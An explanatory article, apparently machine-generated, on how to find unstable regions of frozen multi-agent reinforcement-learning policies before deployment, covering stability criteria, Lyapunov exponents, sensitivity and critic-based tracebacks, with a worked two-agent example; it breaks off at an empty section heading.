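# Finding where a learned multi-agent policy becomes unstable before it is deployed

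## How separately trained agents form one system, and what makes it unstable

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents, such as vehicles, robots or players in a game, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. After each action, an agent receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward over time. Training produces a policy, usually a neural network, that picks the agent's actions based on what it observes.

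Agents that run in the same place form one system, which can misbehave even when each agent behaves well alone. In a line of vehicles, a light tap on the brakes at the front can become a hard stop at the back. Controllers that share a task can all correct the same error and overshoot. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, states that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation although these systems will soon interact, and that errors tolerable in one agent can compound across a network.

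Small cases have already occurred on city streets. In October 2026, pedestrians in Austin, Texas, filmed a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab blocking one another on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) calls it the first three-way showdown on film. The Waymo kept edging forward, the Cybercab backed up and returned several times, and none of the cars got through, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 (2026), in *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁*. Each car ran its own company's software and had no means of negotiating with the others.

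A developer who wants to find such situations before release needs to know which combinations of states and actions lead to trouble. This requires defining exactly what the system is and what counts as trouble.

### Joint states and the closed loop

The joint state combines the states of all agents at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of four vehicles. The joint action combines all their actions at that moment. If each of four agents has five possible actions, there are 625 joint actions, and a fifth agent raises the number to 3,125. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) point out in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, because of this exponential growth, testing several agents takes more work than testing one.

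The closed loop is the agents and their environment running together, so that each action changes what the agents see next. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) gives its standard form:

x(next) = f(x, π(x)) = g(x)

Here x is the joint state, π stacks the policies of all the agents, and f is the environment's rule, such as the physics of the vehicles. Substituting the policies into f gives g, in which no actions are left to choose. The starting joint state then determines everything that follows or, if the environment or the policies involve chance, the probabilities of what follows. A tester can therefore go through the joint states and check where g leads from each.

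All this assumes that the policies are frozen, meaning that their parameters do not change after release. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats the actions of frozen agents and the state of the environment as the system's variables, and the network weights as constants. Once agents adapt, their strategies also become variables, which change according to the learning algorithm and its settings. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models each agent's learning update as a dynamical system in the space of its parameters. A map of joint states made for one set of weights may be wrong after the weights change. The policies below are frozen except where learning is the subject.

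An agent with fixed weights can behave differently around other agents than it does alone. Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, ran two copies of GPT-2, a small language model, with identical fixed weights for 200 rounds and counted how often each produced a certain category of text. Each copy did so in about 4% of rounds when run alone. When only one copy read the other's messages, its rate rose to about 25%. When both read each other's messages, both rates rose. A recording of a third copy's messages had about the same effect as a live partner, so different input was enough to cause the change without a feedback loop. GPT-2 is an old model, and the category is a label from the experimenters' classifier rather than a harm, so the result supports only the modest claim that the same weights can end up in different states when the other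 agents change.

### Stable alone, unstable together

Two controllers that are each stable alone can be unstable together. Suppose a shared deviation grows by 20% a step if nobody acts, and each of two agents subtracts 1.2 times the deviation. Either agent alone brings it to zero in one step. Both together turn x into 1.2x − 1.2x − 1.2x = −1.2x, so the deviation changes sign and grows by 20% every step. Barakat, Lazarsfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances*, study agents that act on one shared state in this way. They define a controller's stability without the other agents' inputs, and for their sharper results they also assume joint stability.

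*Stability Despite Misalignment* (Yıldırım, Collins and Ferguson, 2026) describes two agents that control a shared state, x(next) = 0.8x + u₁ + u₂, where each agent chooses an input u between −50 and 50. Each agent plans three steps ahead and predicts the other's inputs from a wrong guess about the other's objective. If both agents run the same design, whether agent 1's or agent 2's, the state settles, and an existing stability condition covers both cases. When each agent runs its own design, zero becomes an unstable equilibrium, and the state moves to about 309 or −309, depending on which side of zero it started. At every step, both agents predict that the state will shrink, but it grows. These controllers compute plans and do not learn, but the same caution applies to learned policies, because a proof that a policy is stable with copies of itself does not show that it is stable with different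 policies.

### A two-agent example

A system small enough to check by hand makes the remaining definitions concrete. Two agents each have a deviation x_i from where they ought to be, such as an error in position. At every step

x_i(next) = 0.8 x_i + a_i, with the action a_i = c x_j,

where x_j is the other agent's deviation. The gain c, which sets how strongly an agent reacts to the other, is 0.1 while both deviations are at most 1 in size, and 0.3 otherwise. One may imagine that training seldom visited the outer zone and left an overreaction there. While the other agent stays at zero, an agent loses a fifth of its deviation at every step and settles.

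An equilibrium is a joint state that the closed loop maps to itself; here the only one is (0, 0). The region of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting states from which the closed loop settles at it. An invariant set is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. The square where both deviations are at most 1 in size is invariant, because each next deviation is at most 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 in size. The larger deviation shrinks by at least 10% a step, so the square also lies within the region of attraction. An invariant set can also lie outside that region. The joint states with both deviations above 1 form an invariant set, since the next values exceed 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, but the closed loop diverges from every one of them.

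Adding and subtracting the two equations shows that, in the outer zone, the sum of the deviations grows by 10% each step while their difference halves. From (2, 2) the pair goes to (2.2, 2.2), then to (2.42, 2.42), and diverges. From (2, −2) the sum is zero, so the pair goes to (1, −1), enters the square and settles. Testing one agent at a time cannot distinguish these cases, because each agent alone settles from both 2 and −2. The size of the deviations alone doesn't determine whether the pair settles either. The pair settles from (1.3, 0) and (10, −10) but diverges from (1.4, 0).

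*Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that the starting states that settle without ever leaving an allowed set form an invariant, open region. Open means that each of these states is surrounded by a small neighbourhood of states that also settle this way. In the two-agent example, the region is not open because the gain jumps, so (1, 1) settles but (1.001, 1.001) diverges. Policies that pick the best-scoring discrete action jump in the same way wherever two actions tie, so a pass at one joint state is weak evidence about the states beside it.

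The map must cover actions as well as states. At (2, 2) each policy chooses an action of 0.6. Actions of 0.3 would bring both agents to 1.9, so the joint state is recoverable and the problem is the actions the agents choose there. Taking the smaller actions for only one step would just delay the divergence, because the old policies would then take the agents from (1.9, 1.9) to (2.09, 2.09). If both agents kept the gain at 0.15 instead, their deviations would shrink by 5% a step and fall back below 1 in 14 steps. The unstable region is therefore the set of joint states, or of pairs of joint state and joint action, from which the closed loop diverges or fails by a stated criterion.

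### Criteria for "unstable"

The traditional test in control theory is whether the system returns to its equilibrium. This test covers the system's whole future and requires neither a reward nor a list of accidents. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an equilibrium as unstable if paths that start arbitrarily close to it can still leave its neighbourhood. An equilibrium that fails to attract nearby paths is not necessarily unstable. For example, a ball moved slightly on a level table does not return to its old position, but it does not run away either. This definition covers only behaviour near the equilibrium. In the two-agent example, (0, 0) is stable by this definition, but an engineer who checked nothing else would release a pair of agents that diverges from (2, 2). In practice, the size of the region of attraction matters most. Even that can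 mislead, because the system may settle in the wrong place, as when three cars stop nose to nose.

Testers can measure how quickly small disturbances grow even if the system has no equilibrium. They start two copies of the system in nearly identical states and track the gap between them. The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which this gap grows. Measuring it can reveal a problem before anything goes wrong, but it can also flag systems that go on to perform well. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports trained single-agent policies in simulated control tasks whose paths began only 0.0001 apart and then diverged, while the system kept circling within a region of high reward. Rapid growth means that the exact path can't be predicted for long, but it doesn't show whether the system will hit something.

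A line of vehicles is string stable if a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one vehicle to the next. *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) distinguishes this from internal stability, which means that the vehicles hold their distance and speed. If each vehicle brakes 10% harder than the one ahead, the tenth follower brakes 2.6 times as hard as the leader, even if every vehicle recovers. A test with a single follower would miss this growth, as *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability* (2026) points out. The same paper warns that string stability does not by itself prevent collisions, since a controller may request more braking than the vehicle can deliver. Adaptive cruise control systems already on the market are not necessarily string stable, according to *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026).

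Entry into a forbidden set is closest to what people actually fear. The engineer can usually list the states that must never occur, such as two robots in one place or a robot on the ground. It is harder to identify the earlier states from which failure can no longer be avoided. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a car on a slope with an engine too weak to climb it. The car has not yet failed, but no sequence of controls can save it. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) call a state viable if some policy can avoid failure from it forever. They extend the idea to pairs of state and action, and call a pair critical if the state is viable but the action makes eventual failure unavoidable.

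The two-agent example has such pairs. Suppose a deviation above 2.05 counts as a collision and ends the run. An agent's deviation shrinks by a fifth each step if it does nothing, so every allowed joint state is viable. At (2, 2), equal positive actions of up to 0.45 stay within the limit, but the policies choose 0.6, so the state and action form a critical pair. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) scores each state by how much room it leaves for viable actions. The state (1, 1) scores higher than (2, 2) because equal positive actions of up to 1.25 stay within the limit there. A state is viable if some policy could avoid failure from it, but a release test has to check the present policies, which fail from (2, 2) even though it is viable.

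The remaining criterion is a low return, where the return is the total reward of a run. Gross and colleagues define a test case as an initial joint state, run the frozen policies from it for up to a set number of steps, and count a failure if the return falls below a threshold. They set the threshold either two standard deviations below the policy's average return or at a low quantile of its returns. This criterion is useful because every environment has a return, and the return varies by degree. Two of their four environments had no condition for terminal failure. In the other two, the condition was met in every recorded episode, so it could not be used to compare test methods.

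The threshold, however, is set from the policy's own returns. A quantile threshold fixes the failure rate in advance, and a threshold far below the policy's average return catches few episodes if the policy is uniformly bad. A low return also doesn't show whether the agents clashed or one of them played badly. Gross and colleagues use the term "coordination failure" only for the clash, in which each agent takes the action it rates highest but the agents' choices are incompatible, and they concede that their measurement does not isolate it. Where an accident has a clear physical form, the decision to release the policy should depend on whether the system enters a forbidden set of states. A return threshold is more useful for failures that can't be defined as a set of states, such as a standoff in which the cars are undamaged but go nowhere.

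### How long to watch

Every test by simulation stops at some step, and the choice of step can reverse the verdict. From (1.9, 0) the two-agent example runs as follows, rounded to two decimals:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest deviation | 1.90 | 1.52 | 1.39 | 1.38 | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 1.86 | 2.04 | 2.24 |

A tester who stops at step 3 has seen the largest deviation fall at every step and records a pass. But the sum of the two deviations has grown from 1.9 to 2.53. The difference between them shrank fast enough to hide this growth, because agent 1 recovered while pulling agent 2 away from zero. The largest deviation doesn't exceed the collision limit of 2.05 until step 9. A ten-step test would catch the failure from this start but miss the one from (1.4, 0), which crosses the limit at step 12.

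Lengthening the runs until the verdicts stop changing helps, but it doesn't prove that even longer runs would give the same verdicts. It is better to stop a run once it enters a known invariant set, a region it cannot leave. In the two-agent example, any run that enters the square where both deviations are at most 1 will settle.

### Feedback loops, cycles, chaos and phase transitions

Interacting agents can go wrong in ways other than divergence. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues treat the agents as a non-linear dynamical system and classify its failures in those terms. In a feedback loop, the system's output returns as input and either amplifies or damps its behaviour. Their main example is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and trading volume rose to almost eight times its level in the same period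 a day earlier. They report that later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. The distinctive danger was that the algorithms acted faster than any human overseer could.

Cycles are common when several agents learn together. Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each action in each state, converges to an optimal policy under modest conditions when a single agent uses it. If several agents with partly conflicting aims use it, their policies can cycle instead. A cycle doesn't necessarily hurt anyone, but it can invalidate a guarantee that depends on convergence. For example, certain auctions reward truthful bidding, but they may no longer do so if automated bidders never settle on a strategy.

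A chaotic system is so sensitive to its starting conditions that its path cannot be predicted far ahead. Research on learning in games has found chaos in many set-ups, and in some it becomes the norm as the number of agents grows. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no such dynamics in frontier AI systems. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) reports that committees of language models reached different decisions after perturbations that should not matter, even when the models ran deterministically. The paper does not formally prove chaos or claim that all such committees are unstable, but its evidence shows that a plausible answer from one run is not necessarily stable.

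A phase transition is an abrupt change in overall behaviour after a small outside change, such as the arrival of new agents. Formally, it is a bifurcation, a parameter value at which attractors appear or vanish. In the two-agent example, one occurs at an outer gain of 0.2. The pair settles from every starting point when the gain is 0.19, but at 0.21 it diverges when started at (2, 2), and a large part of the plane is no longer in the region of attraction. Slight retraining could move a learned policy past such a value without much effect on its average reward.

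Most of this research concerns small abstract games and simple learning algorithms, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge, and much of it concerns agents that are still learning. The arithmetic above shows that frozen policies can also produce loops, cycles and abrupt transitions, but we can't tell from these games how often they do so in large deployed systems.

### What to write down before mapping

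A map of the unstable region is valid only for the conditions under which it was drawn. The first of these is the operating range, the set of joint states in which the system may start or which it may later enter. In the two-agent example, a range of deviations up to 1 contains no unstable states, but a range up to 2 contains many.

Adding agents can make a stable system unstable. Suppose that at each step every agent keeps 0.8 of its own deviation and adds 0.1 times the deviation of each other agent. If all deviations start equal, they shrink by 10% a step with two agents, stay the same with three, and grow by 10% a step with four, however small they were at the start. A stability map made for three agents therefore can't be relied on for four. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related effect in training, where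 independent learners moved between stable coordination, fragile coordination and jammed disorder as the size of the environment and the density of agents changed.

The record should also identify the simulator, including its time step, noise and actuator limits. The actuator limits are easy to neglect but can matter a great deal. In the example by Yıldırım and colleagues, the state comes to rest at about 6.18 times the input bound, so a simulator with the wrong bound would give the wrong final state.

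Partners belong on the list because a policy can fail even with agents trained by the same algorithm. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that learned policies may fail to cooperate when they differ only in the random seed, the number that determines the chance events of training. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), however, paired driving policies from five independent training runs and found that they did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. Since both outcomes occur, the tester has to specify the partners and test the policy with them.

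The last item in the record is the failure criterion, with its threshold and horizon. The complete record for the two-agent example is as follows. Two agents use the policies given above, and each is the other's only partner. The simulation has no noise and follows the stated equations. Both deviations start at no more than 2 in size, and a run fails if either exceeds 2.05 within 20 steps.

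## Measuring how fast a small disturbance grows from a given state

A tester with a frozen policy and a simulator can start by estimating the Lyapunov exponent at individual joint states, which takes little compute. States from which nearby runs separate quickly are worth examining more closely.

### The largest Lyapunov exponent

The rate at which the gap between two nearby runs widens is

λ = (1/t) · ln(gap after t steps / gap at the start)

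The largest Lyapunov exponent is the value that λ approaches as the starting gap goes to zero and the run grows long. If it is positive, a small gap grows by a factor of e^λ per step on average and doubles every 0.693/λ steps. If it is negative, the two runs converge.

In the outer zone of the two-agent example, a disturbance that shifts both deviations equally grows by 10% each step. Its exponent is ln 1.1, or about 0.095 per step, and it doubles in about 7.3 steps. A disturbance that shifts the deviations in opposite directions halves each step, so its exponent is −0.69. A system has as many exponents as its state has dimensions, but the largest soon determines the overall growth rate because almost every disturbance has a component in the fastest-growing direction. Inside the square where both deviations are at most 1, the two exponents are −0.105 and −0.36, so every small disturbance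 dies out.

### Estimating the exponent from runs

Few learned policies allow such algebra, so testers estimate the exponents by simulation. Benettin and colleagues published the usual procedure in 1980:

1. Choose a starting joint state and add one tiny disturbance for each dimension of the state, all perpendicular to one another.
2. Run the undisturbed copy and the disturbed copies for a few steps.
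3. Make the disturbances perpendicular again, record how much each has grown, and reset them all to their original size.
4. Repeat many times, add up the logarithms of the growth factors, and divide by the total number of steps.

The reset matters because once two runs are as far apart as a bounded system allows, the gap stops growing and the estimate sinks towards zero. The perpendicular step matters because all disturbances turn towards the fastest-growing direction. In the outer zone of the two-agent example, a disturbance of size 1 to agent 1 alone becomes (1.297, 1.296) after ten steps, and one to agent 2 alone becomes (1.296, 1.297), which is almost the same disturbance. Without the perpendicular step, both would yield the largest exponent and the other exponent would be lost.

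A short run can give an estimated growth rate with the wrong sign. When the example starts at (2, 2) and only agent 1 is disturbed, the gap first shrinks by 15%, because half of the disturbance lies in the direction in which disturbances decay. The estimated rate is −0.019 after three steps, 0.061 after ten and 0.092 after a hundred.

The sum of all the exponents gives the rate at which a small volume of states grows or shrinks. Young and Pugeault's *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a system stable if the largest exponent is negative, unstable if both the largest exponent and the sum are positive, and chaotic if the largest exponent is positive but the sum is negative. The chaotic label assumes that the runs stay within bounds, which a tester should check before using it. The outer zone of the two-agent example would count as chaotic, with a largest exponent of 0.095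 and a sum of −0.60, but the pair diverges from (2, 2).

### Good rewards, chaotic motion

In the same paper, Young and Pugeault applied the procedure to trained single-agent policies. They trained three policies for each combination of three learning algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) and seven simulated control tasks, which ranged from moving a point mass to making a two-legged walker run. They used disturbances of 0.0001, 20 initial states, and runs of 1,000 steps with a reset every ten steps.

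With no controller acting, the largest exponent was zero in every task, so the sensitivity came from the policies. SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on the three easy tasks. On the four harder ones, all three algorithms produced positive exponents with a negative sum, although they earned good rewards. The averages for Dreamer V3, with the doubling times they imply, were:

| Task | Reward (maximum 1,000) | Largest exponent | Steps to double |
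|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 869.5 | 0.0326 | 21 |
| Cartpole Balance | 978.6 | 0.0249 | 28 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 781.4 | 0.0149 | 47 |
| Walker Stand | 973.0 | 0.1688 | 4 |
| Walker Walk | 948.6 | 0.1614 | 4 |
| Walker Run | 646.3 | 0.1345 | 5 |
| Cheetah Run | 737.7 | 0.0337 | 21 |

A high reward does not rule out a high exponent, since Walker Stand has the second-highest reward and the highest exponent. Sensitivity to small disturbances can still reduce the reward in particular runs. In Walker Walk, several runs of a SAC policy started with torso angles within a thousandth of a degree of one another, but they separated after about 50 steps and earned different total rewards.

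Small disturbances can grow because the reward leaves part of the motion unconstrained. Young and Pugeault (2026) point out in *GIFT* that the reward for making a simulated humanoid walk constrains only the height, angle and speed of its torso, so the policy has no reason to steady the rest of the body. They estimated exponents from 100 initial states by multiplying the derivatives of the one-step rule along each run instead of simulating disturbed copies. The estimated exponent for SAC on this task was 0.1918, and further training against divergence lowered it to 0.0034.

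Their results also show that ranking policies by exponent alone can be misleading. PPO, another learning algorithm, had an exponent of only 0.0117 on the same task, but its reward was 27.6, against 919.6 for SAC. A humanoid that can't walk may well be less sensitive than one that can, so a low exponent is good only if the policy also performs its task.

Averages over starting states are also unsuitable for a map. If half of the starts in the two-agent example diverge and half settle, the average exponent is about −0.005, which looks stable. Both papers report interquartile means, which drop the highest quarter of the values. That is sensible for comparing algorithms, but a tester looking for bad states needs that quarter and should keep the value for each start.

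### Measurements with several agents

Nobody seems to have repeated this survey on frozen multi-agent policies trained by reinforcement learning. *Digital Twins for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports exponents for simulated networks of 8 to 64 agents. The largest exponent was negative where the agents moved towards consensus, near zero for coupled oscillators, and positive for coupled maps chosen because they are chaotic. The method therefore works with many agents, but these agents followed fixed rules, not learned policies. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* studies learning agents, but it applies the tools to how their parameters change during training, and an unstable training run can still produce a stable policy, or a stable run an unstable one.

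Sinha, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions*, come closer to what a tester needs. They fix the joint policy, approximate the system near its normal state by a matrix, and compute the spectral radius, which is the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue. The logarithm of the spectral radius is the largest Lyapunov exponent at that state, so a small disturbance grows when the spectral radius exceeds 1. They tested this prediction on an epidemic model with 500 random networks of 500 nodes each. An infected node recovered with probability 0.5 per step and infected each neighbour with probability 0.1, so the spectral radius is 0.5 plus 0.1 times the largest eigenvalue of the network. An outbreak should therefore spread when that eigenvalue exceeds 5, or roughly when each node has more than five neighbours.

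The spectral radius correlated strongly with both the number of infections and the distance they travelled. Infections also spread much further from nodes with a large share in the fastest-growing direction than from nodes with a small share. For a fleet of agents, this suggests disturbing each agent separately, since testing one average agent may give a misleading result. However, the experiment had no control actions, and the first node stayed infected throughout, so it tested a constant disturbance rather than a single brief one.

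*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* measures this growth in committees of five language models, which discuss a choice among three policy options for 20 rounds and state their preferences in each round. The exponent is the slope of the logarithm of the average distance between runs, fitted over rounds 3 to 20. In one health-policy scenario, with identical prompts and the sampling temperature at zero, the slope was 0.022 per round for five copies of one model and 0.095 for a mixture of models. At these rates, the distance between runs doubles in 31 rounds for the identical models, which is longer than the whole discussion, and in about seven rounds for the mixture. Assigning roles raised the slope for the identical models to 0.054 but lowered it for the mixture to 0.052, so the effects of mixing models and assigning roles are not additive.

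These runs used commercial services whose outputs vary slightly even when the input doesn't change, so new noise may have entered in every round. The paper's deterministic runs had no such noise and also diverged. But their prompts were worded differently, which is not an infinitesimal disturbance, and 18 rounds is a short run. The slopes can be used to rank committee designs, but not to compare them with the walker, whose exponents are a different measure.

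### A sensitivity score for one agent

An exponent describes the whole system and doesn't show which agent is responsible. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses derivatives of the trained networks to identify that agent. The method first considers each agent separately.

At each step, they take the action a* that the agent currently rates most probable and define a cost

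J(o) = −ln π(a* | o)

where o is the agent's observation. The cost is near zero when the agent is sure of its choice and rises as it becomes less sure. They then add a small change η to the observation and compare the new cost with a straight-line prediction:

score = J(o + η) − [J(o) + slope of J at o × η]

This difference is the Taylor remainder. It is large where the cost curves sharply, so a small change in the observation can alter the agent's choice more than you would expect from the slope.

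Suppose an agent with observation o brakes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−10o)) and otherwise keeps going. At o = 0 the two actions are equally likely, and changing o by 0.1 gives a remainder of about 0.12. At o = 1 the agent is almost certain to brake, and the same change gives a remainder of about 0.00002. A large remainder therefore identifies states where the two actions are almost equally likely. In those states, a small change in the observation can switch the action of a policy that picks the more probable one.

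Some agents are always more sensitive than others, so a raw score means little without a comparison. Shefin and colleagues record each agent's normal range of scores in runs without faults. During a failing run, they flag any agent whose score leaves its range, and they provisionally treat the first flagged agent as the source of the failure.

### How one agent's action affects another

The first agent to show a large score may not be the one that went wrong, because a small error by one agent can push a more sensitive teammate over its threshold sooner. Shefin and colleagues trace effects between agents using the critic, a learned estimate of future reward. Many multi-agent algorithms train a critic for each agent that takes the joint state and joint action as input, so it contains information about how the agents affect one another. If an algorithm's only critic ignores actions, they fit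 a suitable one afterwards on recorded runs.

Let Q_i be agent i's critic and a_j the action of agent j. They treat −Q_i as a cost and calculate two numbers at each step:

- G is the size of the first derivative of this cost with respect to a_j. It measures how strongly a small change in j's action affects i's expected reward.
- D is the second derivative along the direction in which the cost changes fastest, multiplied by G². If it is positive, the effect gets steeper as j's action moves in the harmful direction. If it is negative, the effect levels off.

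A pair of agents is "critical" at moments when G is high and D is positive, and "robust" when G is low and D is zero or negative.

In the two-agent example, suppose agent 1's critic is exact and the agent's cost is the square of its own deviation two steps ahead. At (2, 2), that deviation is 2.42 and agent 2's action affects it through the gain of 0.3, so G = 2 × 2.42 × 0.3 = 1.45 and D = 0.38. At (0.5, 0.5), inside the stable square, G is 0.08 and D is 0.0001. D is positive at both states, as it is for any squared cost that the action affects, so G has to be used instead of the sign of D to distinguish the state that diverges from the one that settles.

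The traceback starts from the first flagged agent. For every other agent, it adds up how far that agent's Taylor score departed from normal in the preceding steps, counting only steps at which D was positive and giving recent ones more weight. It then moves to the agent with the largest total and repeats the calculation, until no remaining agent has a noticeable influence or the next agent is already in the chain. In one run with five agents, an attacker controlled agent 3 from step 5 to step 8, but agent 1 crossed its threshold first, at step 7. The traceback led from agent 1 to agent 3.

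Shefin and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In Simple Spread, three or five agents must spread out over a set of landmarks. In a small StarCraft II battle, three units fight three opponents. For each task they used policies from two training algorithms, MADDPG and HATRPO, and forced one agent to take its worst action. The first flag alone identified the attacked agent in 84.0% to 99.1% of cases, depending on the task and algorithm, and the traceback raised this to between 88.2% and 99.4%. When the first flag fell on a teammate downstream of the attacked agent, the traceback correctly identified the attacked agent in 40% to 71% of cases.

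A traceback assumes that one agent fails first, but neither does in the two-agent example. Both agents act exactly as trained, and the pair diverges because of how their policies combine. If one agent happened to cross its threshold earlier, a traceback would still identify that agent as the source, and an engineer who retrained only that agent might miss the cause.

### The same disturbance at critical and robust moments

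Shefin and colleagues tested whether critical moments really are more dangerous than robust ones, the question that matters most to a tester mapping unstable states. For each pair of runs, they used the same episode and the same two agents, i and j. They replaced j's action with the same attack action, at a critical moment in one run and at a robust moment in the other, and compared the consequences for i over equally long windows. They ran 3,000 pairs in Simple Spread with three agents, 10,000 with five agents, and 600 in StarCraft.

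The table shows, for each of three measures, the percentage of pairs in which the critical moment had the worse outcome. Chance alone would give 50%.

| Task | Algorithm | Longer instability | Larger drop in reward | Larger drop in the critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | MADDPG | 77.7 | 48.4 | 51.2 |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | HATRPO | 74.0 | 62.3 | 59.6 |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | MADDPG | 71.3 | 51.2 | 49.9 |
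| Simple Spread, 5 agents | HATRPO | 82.4 | 56.6 | 72.1 |
| StarCraft II | MADDPG | 54.5 | 47.7 | 53.2 |
| StarCraft II | HATRPO | 59.7 | 52.7 | 45.7 |

In Simple Spread, critical moments led to longer instability in 71% to 82% of pairs. In StarCraft, the figure was 54.5%, barely outside the 46% to 54% range that chance alone would often produce with 600 pairs. Pairs from the same episode are also not independent, so the evidence may be weaker than this comparison suggests. Shefin and colleagues attribute the StarCraft result to noisy derivatives. StarCraft actions are discrete, so the method has to treat them as continuous before it can differentiate, and MADDPG's exploration adds more noise.

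A bigger problem is the choice of outcome. "Instability" here means the number of steps for which agent i's Taylor score stays outside its normal range, so the experiment uses one sensitivity score to predict another. When measured by loss of reward, critical moments were worse in 48% to 62% of pairs, and in half of the six rows the figure was within about two and a half points of 50%, the level expected by chance. Shefin and colleagues conclude that their measure reveals weaknesses that reward misses. That may be right, since the effects of a short disturbance can take time to reach the reward. But many of the flagged disturbances doing no lasting harm would produce the same numbers, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. On this evidence, the critic scores are useful for deciding where to test first in a task like Simple Spread, but they are too weak to rule out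 instability at a state.

### Whether the growth continues

A disturbance that grows at first can later die out. In the two-agent example, the joint states (2, 2), (1.3, 0) and (2, −2) all lie in the outer zone and have the same largest one-step growth factor, 1.1. Only the first leads to divergence, while from the other two the pair enters the stable square within two steps.

A disturbance can grow at first and then fade, even when the rules stay the same. *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2026) bounds how strongly agents influence one another with the sum of two terms, the environment's own sensitivity and the effect of actions multiplied by how sharply the policies react. In its two-agent example, each agent keeps 0.6 of its own disturbance at every step, and agent 2 also receives 0.6 of agent 1's. If both disturbances start at 1, agent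 2's rises to 1.2, then falls to 1.08 and 0.86, and eventually vanishes. A test that rejects any one-step growth would wrongly reject this system. The spectral radius describes growth over repeated steps, and its value here, 0.6, is below 1, which correctly shows that the disturbance dies out.

In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) measured how often a local change alters the final decision of a committee of five language-model agents. They scored each word choice by the margin between the model's first and second candidates, then disturbed the model's internal state. The text changed within ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials at low-margin positions, and in none of 2,560 trials at high-margin positions. The margin was therefore a very good guide to where the text could change. They continued 15 of the changed discussions to the end.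 All 15 kept a different wording, but only four showed a change in the agents' preferences or decision, and three ended with a different final decision. Fifteen selected cases can't establish a rate, but they show that the text can change without affecting the result.

### How far the region extends

A tester can see the extent of a region by scoring a grid of states over a fixed number of steps. Nasir and Zenati (2025) do this for frozen single-agent policies in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*. They run the closed loop from each grid point for T steps, compare its end point with those of its neighbours, and compute the greatest stretching in any direction. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent is the logarithm of that stretching, divided by T.

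High growth rates often form a ridge along the boundary between states with different outcomes. In the two-agent example, a run from (1.373, 0) settles while one from (1.374, 0) diverges. After 20 steps these two runs are 6.3 apart, a growth rate of 0.44 per step. Neighbouring runs that start around (2, 2) and both diverge separate at no more than 0.095 per step. The ridge shows where the boundary is, but the tester still has to run the system to learn which side is bad. A ridge is also not necessarily a fault. Nasir and Zenati welcome one beside an obstacle, because it can mean that the policy steers runs away from the obstacle.

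The same scores also give a weak guarantee. If no state in a convex region has a finite-time exponent above σ, two runs that start there can separate by at most a factor of e^(σT). For a policy that balances a pendulum, the highest score near the goal was 0.7158 over 20 steps, which allows growth by a factor of 1.6 million. The bound therefore guarantees a final separation below 0.05 only if the starting disturbance is smaller than 0.00000003. No real sensor is that accurate, yet the simulated runs all converged on the goal. The bound assumes the worst stretching everywhere in the region and covers only the 20 steps.

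The number of states in a grid also grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Ten points per dimension make 100 states in two dimensions and 100 million in eight. For a lunar lander with eight state variables, Nasir and Zenati scored only positions and set the speeds and the angle to zero. Two landers have 16 variables, and in most of their dangerous joint states they would be moving towards each other. A grid with all speeds set to zero leaves those states out.

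## Searching for failing situations by simulation

A search runs the policies from a limited number of situations, using the results or some other signal to choose what to try next. It can therefore include speeds, angles and other variables that would make a full grid too large to simulate. However, it only finds examples of failure and does not show whether the policies would fail in states it never tried.

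### From choosing variables to a confirmed failure

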